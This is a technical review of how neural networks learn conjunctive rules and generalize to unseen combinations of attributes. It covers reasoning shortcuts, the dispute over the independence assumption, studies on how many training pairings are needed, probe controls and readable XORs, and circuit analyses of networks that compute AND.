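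An experiment on digit parity shows both failures. The network had to decide whether the sum of two digits was odd. The training set included odd-odd, even-even and odd-even pairs, but no even-odd pairs. The network can fit these labels by computing each digit's parity (1 for odd, 0 for even) and subtracting the second from the first, which gives −1 instead of 1 for the missing even-odd pairs.

A concept bottleneck model without condition labels scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the missing ones, which suggests that it learned a wrong rule rather than guessed. Labels for every digit raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40. Training the rule layer directly on true digit values and their labels did not raise the score by itself, but combining this training with the digit labels raised it to 0.97. Even then, the rule layer scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when tested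 separately, and its score varied widely between runs.

On the ordinary version of the parity task, condition labels improved both the concepts and the learned rule. Reconstruction and the term that encourages even use of concept values brought no further benefit, alone or together. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture, kept the network from merging different digits into one concept but didn't make the concepts correct. All these networks processed the digits separately, so the experiments can't show how much separate processing helped.

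Some tasks have no joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that on these tasks, under a mild condition on the rule layer, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended meaning. Adding two digits is one such task, and most of their models learned it with concept scores of 0.87 or more without being given the rule of addition.

### The dispute over independence

DeepProbLog and most similar systems compute the probability of a combination of concept values by multiplying the probabilities of the separate values, as in the formula ab above. This independence assumption does not imply separate processing, because two units can each receive the whole picture and still have their outputs multiplied. Such a network can implement any of the 27 mappings.

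In 2024, Emile van Krieken and colleagues argued that the independence assumption pushes networks towards overconfident solutions. Their example was a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, tested the claim by representing each lamp with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off. The label was positive if at most one lamp was on. This reverses the labels of the running conjunction, so the both-true cell is the only negative one.

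The researchers trained one network for each lamp and multiplied the outputs. The networks learned to recognise both lamps in all four combinations of on and off, although they received only the combined label. The researchers then trained a single network that received both digits and chose among the four combinations directly. It recognised the both-on combination, but tended to assign every allowed input to the same one of the three allowed combinations. An earlier theorem explains this by showing that, among answers consistent with the label, each training step strengthens the one that already scores highest.

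Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires attribute the 2024 result to the training data, not to independence. The data included only examples that obeyed the constraint, so the network never received a picture with both lamps on. When they also left out those pictures, their own networks answered "both off" for every input. For a conjunction such as "red and square", this is like training without any red squares, so a unit that always outputs "false" fits every training example.

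van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the test could not settle the question because it contains no reasoning shortcut for networks that process each digit separately. The both-on cell reveals both digits completely, and once a network recognises a 1, the mixed pairs teach it to recognise a 0. This is the argument by which only one of the 16 mappings survived above.

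They therefore added a task that does have a shortcut, in which the label states whether the two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. Of 20 runs with independent outputs, 11 learned this reversed reading with high confidence. Ideally, the network would give probability 1/2 to each of the two readings, but a network with independent outputs can't do this. If it gives each digit probability 1/2 of being a 1, the probabilities multiply, so each of the four combinations gets 1/4 and the predicted label is no better than chance.

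They compared this network with two that can represent dependence. One chooses directly among the four combinations, and the other reads the first digit and then uses its answer when reading the second. They also tried a loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all combinations the label allows. The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Every network in the table had label accuracy above 99.7%.

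| Network | Loss | Digits correct, lamp task | Digits correct, "differ" task | Calibration error, "differ" task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | standard | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Four combinations at once | standard | 69.3% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| Four combinations at once | even spread | 75.7% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| One digit after the other | standard | 99.9% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| One digit after the other | even spread | 88.8% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

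Each side is right about its own task. The independent network learned the lamps almost perfectly, but its predictions could not reflect the right uncertainty when a shortcut existed. The reply's preferred network, which reads one digit after the other, could do either, but each required a different loss. With the even-spread loss, its accuracy on the lamps fell to 89%.

The lamp networks seem more likely to have succeeded because they received separate inputs than because they assumed independence. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires changed both at once. The network in the fourth row reads one digit after the other and doesn't assume independence, yet it did just as well. Van Krieken and colleagues report that it did so only because they let very little information about the first digit reach the classifier for the second. When they joined the two digits freely, the network again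 settled on one allowed combination.

For a conjunction, whether independence matters depends on which near misses are missing from the training data. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that an independent network can represent uncertainty between several readings only if the uncertain values can vary freely without changing the label. Suppose each unit receives its own part of the input, and the only missing examples are those where A holds and B fails. When both conditions fail, unit A outputs "false", so unit B's output can't affect the label. The network could therefore output 1/2 for B whenever B fails, and would then give an A-only example a 50% chance of being positive. The standard loss doesn't favor this output, but nothing prevents it.

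If the training data include neither kind of near miss, the labels allow three combinations of outputs for a both-false example: both units output "false", or either one outputs "true" and the other "false". An even mixture of the three would make each unit "true" with probability 1/3. A network that treats the units as independent would multiply these probabilities and give the example a 1/9 chance of a positive label, which training penalises. To avoid the penalty entirely, at least one unit must output "false" with certainty, although the data don't determine which.

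## How many combinations must be seen before separate attributes are learned

Labels for every condition help a network with a concept layer, but the digit-parity experiment showed that they don't guarantee correct answers on combinations missing from training. Most research on new combinations supplies these labels from the start and examines how many combinations the network must be trained on.

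The usual test uses attributes with several values each, such as colour and shape, so a condition like "red" is one value of an attribute. Researchers train a network to name both the colour and the shape on some of the pairings, then test it on the rest. Every colour and every shape appears in training, so a green triangle in the test is new only as a pairing.

### More pictures or more pairings

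*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) describes each training set by two numbers, n and k. Each of the two attributes has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other attribute. On an n-by-n grid of all pairings, the training pairings run along the diagonal and wrap around at the edge. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the first colour appears with shapes 1 and 2, the second with 2 and 3, the third with 3 and 4, and the fourth with 4 and 1. The other eight of the 16 pairings are used for the test. Each pairing has many pictures, which differ in unlabelled properties such as position.

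The pictures came from six datasets, including coloured handwritten digits, drawn shapes, rendered objects, animals against different backgrounds, and photographs of real objects. The network was a ResNet-50 with one output layer for each attribute. Uselis and colleagues deliberately made the task easy. They even chose the training checkpoint that scored highest on the test pairings, so their accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

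With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were right on nearly all the pairings they had seen. On unseen pairings, digit recognition fell by about 78 points, to roughly 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This can happen because each colour appears with only two of the three digits in training, so it becomes evidence against the third digit, which is the right answer in every test picture of that colour. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3 to 17 points.

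More pictures of the same pairings barely helped. The main experiment testing this used n = 3 and k = 1, with 7,500 to 30,000 pictures for two datasets and up to 120,000 for two others. Accuracy on unseen pairings stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. Using k = 1 weakens this evidence, because every red shape might be a square and every square red. Either attribute then predicts both labels, so no number of such pictures can show which attribute goes with which label. But extra pictures didn't help on the photographs of real objects either, where k was 2.

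Training on more pairings improved accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, accuracy rose from 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of ten colours to 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A Vision Transformer's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 94.5%. On a set of irregular drawn shapes, though, the ResNet-50 reached only 80.1% even when each shape appeared in 13 of 14 colours. The share of combinations needed evidently varies between pairs of attributes.

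Accuracy also rose when n increased and k stayed fixed, although the training set then covered a smaller share of the grid. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found a similar effect in models that generate a picture from a requested colour and shape. They varied the number of colours each shape appeared in while keeping the training set at about 15,000 pictures. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, about 40% of the pictures generated for unseen pairings were correct. With four colours per shape, accuracy ranged from 59% to 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. In a separate experiment with fixed coverage, tripling the number of pictures brought no consistent gain. Greater coverage improved neither skill when shape was combined with the number of objects, mostly because the models drew objects that touched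 and merged.

### When the activations become a sum

To find out why the networks failed on new pairings, Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' activations. They trained probes on pictures from all pairings, including those the networks had never seen. They also tested whether the activations form a linearly factored representation, in which the activation vector for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Their measure, R², is the share of the variation in the activations that such sums explain.

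| Share of pairings in training | Probe accuracy | Fit to a sum | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | below 80% | poor | about chance |
| About 25% to 75% | close to 100% | partial | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | close to 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

Uselis and colleagues call these three phases of feature learning. The phases are groups of separately trained networks, ordered by how many pairings each network was trained on, not stages of one training run.

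In the middle group, the activations contain the colour and shape of pairings left out of the network's training, and a probe trained on every pairing can read them. The network's own output layers still misclassify many of these pictures because they learned only from the training pairings. A boundary between squares and circles that works for red and blue shapes may be in the wrong place for green ones. If the activations are sums of a colour part and a shape part, changing the colour shifts squares and circles by the same amount in the same direction, and a boundary parallel to these shifts works for every colour.

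### Why two partners per value can be enough

Suppose the activations are exact sums. Write r, b and g for the vectors of red, blue and green, and s, c and t for those of square, circle and triangle. With n = 3 and k = 2, training shows six of the nine sums:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | r + s | r + c | unseen |
| Blue | unseen | b + c | b + t |
| Green | g + s | unseen | g + t |

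The vector for a red triangle follows from three of the others:

(r + c) − (b + c) + (b + t) = r + t.

Blue squares and green circles work the same way. We can also get the differences between colours from the training cells, since (r + c) − (b + c) = r − b. If the colour vectors average to zero and so do the shape vectors, the six sums determine all six vectors. A classifier can then find the colour part of any new picture and ignore the shape part. Uselis and colleagues prove this for every n, so with ten colours and ten shapes, 20 of the 100 pairings are enough.

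The proof requires several things besides exact sums:

- The colour vectors must not overlap with the shape vectors. If r − b equalled s − c, no classifier could tell a change of colour from a change of shape.
- Unlabelled properties such as position must average out within each training cell.
- The training cells must form a connected chain. If red and blue appear only with squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars, every value has two partners, but nothing links red to triangles. The diagonal design avoids this.

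The paper treats the 2n equations as independent, but adding and subtracting them alternately around the chain always gives zero, so one is redundant. The zero averages also supply the missing information, a role the paper does not mention.

More importantly, the proof assumes a representation that is already a sum, so it doesn't show how a network acquires one. The ResNet-50 needed more than 75% of the pairings before its activations were close to a sum. Two partners per value are enough to fit a new output layer to a finished representation, which is much easier than training the whole network.

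When there are many attributes, a small fraction of the combinations can be enough. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives a bound for combinations drawn at random, again assuming an additive structure. With m attributes of d values each, more than 2c(md + d log d) draws are enough to generalize to all d^m combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c. For six attributes of ten values and 90% probability, that is about 1,700 draws for a million combinations. The bound isn't useful for small grids. For two attributes of ten values, it gives more draws than there are combinations.

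Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result in the other direction. They fix the representation, train linear output layers on it by gradient descent, and consider attributes with two values each. They require every permitted training set to produce correct answers on the whole grid, and each picture to get the same probabilities whichever training set is used. Under these requirements, the representation must be a sum of one component per attribute, and the direction that separates red from blue must be perpendicular to the one that separates squares from circles. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, which they call an idealisation. A network that generalises well from one particular training set could still have a different structure.

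### Networks trained in advance on large collections

Large pretrained networks have seen far more combinations than these training sets contain, so their representations might already be sums. Uselis and colleagues tested this on CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, and on versions of DINO, which used unlabeled ones. They computed a vector for each attribute value from k = 2 pairings, as in the proof, and used these vectors to classify the unseen pairings.

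The results depended heavily on the attribute. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute in every dataset, and all the models did so for the backgrounds of the animal pictures. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. No model was right on everything, though a model whose activations were exact sums would have been.

The researchers then allowed more flexible classifiers with two hidden layers and varied the share of pairings in training. On the irregular drawn shapes, accuracy on unseen pairings was:

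| Pretrained network | 25% of pairings | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Vision Transformer, DINO | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Vision Transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |

Pretraining helped, but every network still gained a great deal from more pairings.

Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured more models, including the SigLIP family. Sums explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the models' activations, compared with 12% to 42% in a baseline. On all three main datasets, models with a better fit were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is a correlation across models, so a common cause, such as better pretraining data, could explain both.

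### How new is a new combination?

When pictures have more than two labelled attributes, a combination can be new to different degrees. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, control this with a similarity index, c. For example, with colour, shape and size as the attributes, training at c = 2 might leave out large red squares but include small red squares, large red circles and large blue squares. At c = 1, it would leave out all red squares, all large red shapes and all large squares. At c = 0, the test contains values that never appeared in training.

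A network that has stored "red square" as a single unit can pass at c = 2, because it has seen red squares of another size, but it fails at c = 1. Earlier studies used different, unstated values of c, which made their results hard to compare. The method also takes less computing time because it removes every relevant block of combinations from one training set, whereas the older approach trained a separate network for each pair of attributes.

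Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models on six datasets and counted a picture as correct only if the model got every attribute right. Nearly all the models were perfect on familiar combinations, but none did well at c = 0. Above that, accuracy mostly rose with c. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when c was above 1 but did poorly at c = 1. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made little difference.

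Networks pretrained on ImageNet generally did worse than networks trained from scratch in the experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues, whereas pretraining helped in those of Uselis and colleagues. One difference is that Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained networks, while Uselis and colleagues left them unchanged and trained only a classifier on top. Fine-tuning might have damaged a useful representation, but neither group tested this explanation.

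The strongest designs gave each attribute some weights of its own. One used a separate network for each attribute. Another, the attribute invariant network, used fewer weights by giving each attribute its own first and output layers and sharing all the layers in between. An error in naming the colour then can't change the first layer used for shape. The table gives accuracy on new combinations for versions of a ResNet-18.

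| Design | Extra weights | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | none | 41.6% | 11.3% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attribute invariant network | 6–16% | 54.0% | 66.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| One network per attribute | 300–600% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 54.0% |

Even a network devoted to shape is far from perfect, since it receives the whole picture and can use colour to predict shape. Both designs also need a label for each attribute, because with only a combined label, training would not require the "shape" layer to learn shape.

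### The same cells with one label

This dependence on labels makes all of the picture experiments above different from the problem of conjunctive rules. Their networks learned colour from colour labels and shape from shape labels, but a network learning the rule "red and square" has to learn both from a single combined label.

If blue squares are missing from training, the combined label matches the shape label on every training picture. A network trained on the combined label therefore receives the same training as one trained only to recognise squares. The usual tests add the colour label, which provides the information that the combined label lacks.

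A perfect representation doesn't close this gap. Suppose colour moves the activations in one direction and shape moves them in another at right angles, as the 2026 theorem requires. For an output layer trained with separate labels, three cells are then enough, provided that one of them differs from each of the other two in a single attribute. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, so it is possible to calculate what a combined label would teach from the same cells:

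| Cells in training | Missing cell | With colour and shape labels | With the combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle, blue square | Blue circle | correct | correct |
| Red square, red circle, blue circle | Blue square | correct | wrong: colour dropped |
| Red square, blue square, blue circle | Red circle | correct | wrong: shape dropped |
| Red circle, blue square, blue circle | Red square | correct | wrong: always negative |

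Separate labels succeed in all four cases, and the combined label only when both near misses are present.

Training on the combined label is more likely to teach both conditions when attributes have more values, because some near misses of each kind can stay in training while others are held out. In the three-by-three grid above, red circles and green squares are both in training and both negative. If each colour and shape has its own direction, all of the same length, the widest-margin classifier starts every picture at −1, adds 1 for red and 1 for square, subtracts 1 for green and 1 for circle, and ignores blue and triangle. It classifies all six training cells correctly, but an unseen blue square and an unseen red triangle both score exactly 0, a tie between positive and negative. With separate labels, the same six cells are enough to classify all three unseen pairings correctly.

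### Final answers and intermediate answers

A network may not find the answer even when the final labels determine it. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply a named sequence of functions to a six-letter string. "Direct" models learned only from the final string, while "step-by-step" models also learned from the string after each function. The final string is like a combined label and the intermediate strings are like labels for each condition, although a string contains far more information than a yes or no.

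In one set of tasks, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random one-to-one table. On new sequences of two to six functions, direct models scored 0%, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. The direct models did not lack information. If A, B, C and D are four such functions, then

AB = (AD)(CD)⁻¹(CB),

so three sequences from training can determine a missing one, just as three cells of the grid determine the red triangle. The direct models simply didn't learn to use this.

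In another set, with functions such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, direct models often did well on new sequences. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, where different sequences compute the same function. For example, finding the most frequent letter and then sorting gives the same result as only finding the most frequent letter, because a single letter is already in order. A direct model scored 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training and 4% when none did.

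The second figure depends on counting two sequences as equivalent if they agree on as little as 1% of inputs. With a threshold of 95%, the sequences counted as new still overlapped partly with the training ones, and accuracy on them rose to 84%. Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs. Training on other implementations of the same function helped considerably, but accuracy on new functions barely improved.

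Step-by-step models also depended on which combinations were in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues use the term "module coverage" for how well the training set covers the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. Coverage is poor if, for example, a function often comes first in the test but rarely did in training. As this mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model, so intermediate labels don't make up for an unbalanced choice of combinations.

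A conjunctive rule can treat different combinations alike, which is a simple counterpart to composition equivalence. The rule "red and square", for example, treats a blue circle and a green triangle alike because both fail both conditions. With eight colours and eight shapes, one of the 64 combinations is a red square, seven are red but not square, seven are square but not red, and 49 are neither. A network that has learned only "red" classifies 57 of the 64 correctly, so it could easily score about 90% on combinations held out at random.

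### A test that would settle it

A direct test would train a network on the combined label alone and hold out some near misses of each kind, while keeping others in training. It would also need to hold out some positives, to catch a network that rejects anything unfamiliar. This is possible if several values satisfy each condition. Suppose the rule is "warm colour and straight-edged shape", and four of eight colours are warm and four of eight shapes have straight edges. The 64 combinations then include 16 positives and 16 near misses of each kind. An experimenter could hold out orange triangles, which are positive, and orange circles and blue triangles, which are near misses. A network that memorises combinations would probably reject the orange triangles, and one that ignores shape would accept the orange circles.

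A second network should be trained on the same pictures with a separate label for each condition. If only the second network succeeds, the combined label caused the first one's failure. If both fail, the training set probably has too few combinations.

Several of the studies above ran parts of this comparison, but none ran all of it. The digit-parity experiment compared how networks trained with and without condition labels performed on missing pairs, though parity is not a conjunction. The Transformer that learned a conjunction of 20 bits was trained with only the combined label and passed a test on unseen near misses, but the conditions in that conjunction all had the same form.

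The nearest evidence for photographs comes from the face experiments of Dasgupta and colleagues, which used one yes-or-no label and held out blond men. As with their film reviews, the training labels fit a conjunctive rule as well as a single-attribute one. If the rule had been "male and not blond", a small ResNet trained on the label "male" would have been right on about 40% of the blond men. If the rule had been "blond and not male", one trained on the label "blond" would have been right on about 50%. The experiments therefore show how a network guesses when the labels fit both rules, but not what it would learn from a few well-chosen near misses.

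SQOOP, a test introduced in *Systematic Generalization* (2018), also has a single yes-or-no label. Each question names two of 36 letters and digits and asks whether one is, for instance, to the left of the other in a picture. The negatives are unusually hard because both named characters are present and each stands in the right relation to some other character, so a network that ignores either name can't tell positives from negatives. During training, each left-hand character appears with only k right-hand ones. *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026), which uses SQOOP, notes that a low k requires more recombination, but that the test covers only simple spatial relations. The larger difference from an ordinary conjunctive dataset is that the question specifies which characters matter, whereas a classifier for "red and square" has to discover that colour and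 shape are relevant.

Naming the attributes seems to help even when the labels are combined. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tested whether models that accept pictures and text can infer a hidden rule about animals from one positive example and a few negatives. A single attribute (shape, texture or pattern) defined each concept, but the examples often fitted a conjunction as well. Both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-VL 32B did better when the prompt named the three attributes, even when it allowed combinations of them. Telling the models only that a single attribute mattered helped Qwen but not Gemma. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the relevant attributes, before choosing between the rules that fitted the examples.

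## What probes and circuit analysis show about the conditions inside a network

Two networks can give the same answers for red squares, other red shapes, and squares of other colours, but compute them differently. Researchers test whether a network has separate internal signals for colour and shape by reading its activations with probes, changing the activations to see how the output changes, or tracing the calculation through the weights.

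### How a probe works and what to compare it with

To fit a probe for colour, a researcher runs the trained network on many pictures, labels each one "red" or "not red", and records one layer's activations for it as a list of numbers, h. The probe is a set of weights w and a constant c, chosen so that w·h + c is positive for red shapes and negative for the others. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on pictures not used to fit it.

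The researcher trains the probe on colour labels, even if the network was trained only on the combined label, so the probe will use any trace of colour in the hidden activations h. Suppose the only hidden unit that responds to redness has a weight of zero in the next layer. A probe could then read whether a shape is red perfectly, although recolouring the shape would never change the network's output. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between what a probe can read and what the network uses a main limitation of the method.

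According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a probe's accuracy depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe itself can learn, and a flexible enough probe can recover anything that the input determines. The accuracy should therefore also be compared with a control, such as the accuracy after retraining the probe on shuffled labels. For sequence models that tracked parity, *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports accuracies of at least 99.97% with the true labels and between 49.8% and 50.2% with shuffled ones, so those probes were not simply memorising.

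Shuffling can't show that training produced the signal. That requires running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports this comparison for a network trained to build drug-like molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and probes for molecular size scored slightly higher on the untrained network. Only the trained network generated good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but these probes couldn't detect it. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from untrained image networks.

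Results from this control vary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in small groups of a language model's dimensions. In untrained versions of two models, none of the 175 features tested passed the threshold, and in a third, 11 did. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites Heap and colleagues, who found that another method of finding features got similar standard scores on trained and random models. The result seems to depend on the property and the method, so each probe needs its own control.

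A failed probe is weak evidence too. It shows only that this kind of probe couldn't read the condition from this layer.

### The puzzle of readable XORs

If colour and shape each have their own direction in the activations, a linear probe can also read "red and square" by adding the two signals, even if the network never combines them. From these two directions alone, a linear probe can't fully read XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two conditions holds. It can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, which gives 75% accuracy when the combinations are equally common.

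In 2024, Sam Marks found that probes could do much better than this on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model. The inputs were true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half contained "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". A linear probe could read the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'" almost perfectly, although the model had no obvious use for it. The same was true of other arbitrary pairs of features, such as the last two words of passages that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

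Marks also shuffled the model's weights as a control. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but their accuracy on the XOR no longer exceeded 75%. Someone else tried the experiment on a different model, using product reviews, and reported early results of over 90% accuracy for the separate properties and at most 75% for the XOR, so the effect may not be universal.

Probes often work on new kinds of input, although readable XORs ought to be a serious problem for them. Suppose a colour probe is trained only on circles. Among circles, "red" and "exactly one of red and square" are the same property, so the probe gives weight to the directions for both. Among squares, the two properties are opposites. If both directions are equally strong, their signals cancel and the probe does no better than chance on squares. Yet a truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements worked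 well on "Bob" statements, though probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to those with it.

This is probably because the XOR signal is weaker. Suppose it shifts the activations a third as far as colour does. As in the earlier comparison of feature strengths, colour then contributes nine points to the score of a probe that compares group averages, and XOR contributes one. XOR adds its point on circles, making ten, and subtracts it on squares, leaving eight, so the probe is correct on both. In the city statements, XOR did account for much less of the variation in the activations than the name and the word "not" did.

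One proposed explanation for the XOR signal itself is interference. The machinery that records one property, such as an attention head, may work slightly differently when it also has to record the other. Write r for the change that redness makes to the activations and s for the change that squareness makes. Without interference, a red square's activations differ from a blue circle's by r + s. With interference, they differ by r + s + d, where d is a small extra change that occurs only when both conditions hold. Because

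(A xor B) = A + B − 2·(A and B),

a probe can read the XOR by adding the signals for r and s and subtracting enough of the signal for d. This works if d points partly in a direction of its own and the activations have little noise.

The shuffled model is some evidence against this explanation, because random layers should also interfere with each other. Marks leaned towards a different explanation, that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with "both hold", and a probe can combine them. This explanation fits the shuffled control better, because a shuffled model has no useful features, but it requires a surprising number of such correlations.

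A probe that can decode colour, shape and their XOR can decode all 16 possible rules for two conditions, so its success on "red and square" is very weak evidence of which rule determines the network's output.

### A single unit that computes AND

Circuit analysis starts from the calculation instead. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. If x1 is 1 when the shape is red and 0 otherwise, and x2 does the same for square, one unit is enough for the conjunction:

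ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

A single ReLU unit can compute the rule "red and square" as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where x1 is 1 for red inputs, x2 is 1 for squares, and each is otherwise 0. The sum inside the ReLU is 1 for a red square, 0 for an input that meets only one condition, and −1 for a blue circle, which the ReLU turns into 0. For n conditions, the constant is −(n − 1). In a unit this simple, the weights show whether the network uses a condition. For example, the weight on x2 is 0 if the unit ignores shape.

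The unit works because its inputs are exactly 0 or 1. A probe for red needs only a threshold that separates red from not red. Suppose a vivid red circle has a colour signal of 3 and a shape signal of 0, while a dull red square has a signal of 1 for each. Probes can read both conditions correctly in both pictures, but the unit outputs 2 for the circle and only 1 for the square. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result, that two properties can be linearly readable in a layer even though no further layer of ReLU units makes their conjunction linearly readable.

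### Many conjunctions on shared neurons

A network with one neuron for each pair of conditions would need 4,950 neurons to cover 100 conditions. Hänni and colleagues ask how few neurons can make the AND of every pair readable, a task they call universal AND. They assume that only a few conditions hold at once.

In this construction, each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs, each with weight 1, and has a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of inputs 3 and 7, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only input 3 is on, each outputs 0 unless another of its inputs is also on, and averaging keeps the effect of these exceptions small.

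The number of neurons then grows more slowly than any power of the number of inputs. It grows roughly with the square root of that number if the inputs are in superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. These results hold for very large networks. If its unknown constants are ignored, the recipe for separate inputs saves neurons only beyond about 10,000 inputs, even with a generous allowance for error.

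Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable without training. For inputs 3 and 7, for example, one group of neurons has weights of the same sign on both inputs, and another has weights of opposite signs. If only one of the inputs is on, both groups have the same average output. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and opposite ones partly cancel. With standard normal weights and no other inputs on, the same-sign group then averages 0.80 and the opposite-sign group 0.33, so the difference between the groups shows whether both are on.

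A probe can thus detect "red and square" in an untrained layer, provided the layer's inputs already encode colour and shape. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such unused features could explain the XORs Marks found. The XOR disappeared in the language model with shuffled weights, which fits poorly with this suggestion, but that deep model is quite unlike the single wide layer in the proof.

### What small trained networks learn

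A construction shows that a circuit is possible but not that training finds it. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on universal AND with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. The trained network's solution differed from the construction, in which each neuron ignores most inputs. Every trained neuron used every input, and its weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

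For any two inputs, this gives four kinds of neuron. With a constant of 0.05 and all other inputs off, their outputs are:

| Weights on the two inputs | Neither on | Only the second on | Only the first on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q: 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| R: −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| S: −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
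| 4·(P + S − Q − R) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single kind of neuron computes AND, but the combination in the last row does. Other inputs add noise, which the output layer reduces by averaging over many neurons of each kind. The network kept this shared solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own, so no neuron was dedicated to a single pair such as "3 and 7". Newgas suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encourages the network to spread the computation across neurons.

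Other combinations of the same four rows give other rules, including XOR, so a probe could read XOR even if nothing downstream used it. Reading XOR would take larger weights than reading one input, since the squared weights on the four kinds of neuron add up to about 267 for XOR and 46 for one input. Training a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights would therefore favour the single input, which may be another reason why probes generalise.

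With three of 100 inputs on, both members of a given pair are on (a positive) in only 0.06% of examples, and exactly one is on (a near miss) in about 6%. Newgas weighted the loss so that positives, near misses and examples with neither input on counted equally. When ten or more inputs were on at once, some networks learned a plain sum for each pair, about 0.4 for each input that was on, so a near miss got half the score of a positive.

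Newgas's network had a separate label for every pair. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, used a single yes-or-no label, which is closer to the combined label. Their network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. The label was positive if both inputs were on in at least one of eight pairs, such as inputs 3 and 11 or inputs 0 and 4. Half of the 30,000 training examples were positive.

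After training, the two inputs in a pair had nearly identical weights on the neurons that counted towards a positive answer. For example, inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, both had positive weights on the same six neurons. Adler and colleagues call such a set a feature channel. Each neuron in it computes a soft version of ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), and the output adds up the results. Channels overlap only slightly. Inputs 3 and 4, which don't form a pair, shared only two of these neurons, so they produced a much weaker signal.

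Other neurons lowered the score for a positive answer when they were active. In these neurons, the two inputs in a pair had opposite weights, so inputs 3 and 11 cancelled if both were on. If only one was on, some of these neurons became active. Adler and colleagues call these neurons negative witnesses. They in effect detect near misses, and in related experiments the network had very few of them when 90% of its training examples were positive.

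The researchers recovered the rule from the weights alone. They paired each input with the other input whose pattern of absolute weights was most similar. When the network had enough training examples to do well on new ones, this method identified almost all the pairs correctly.

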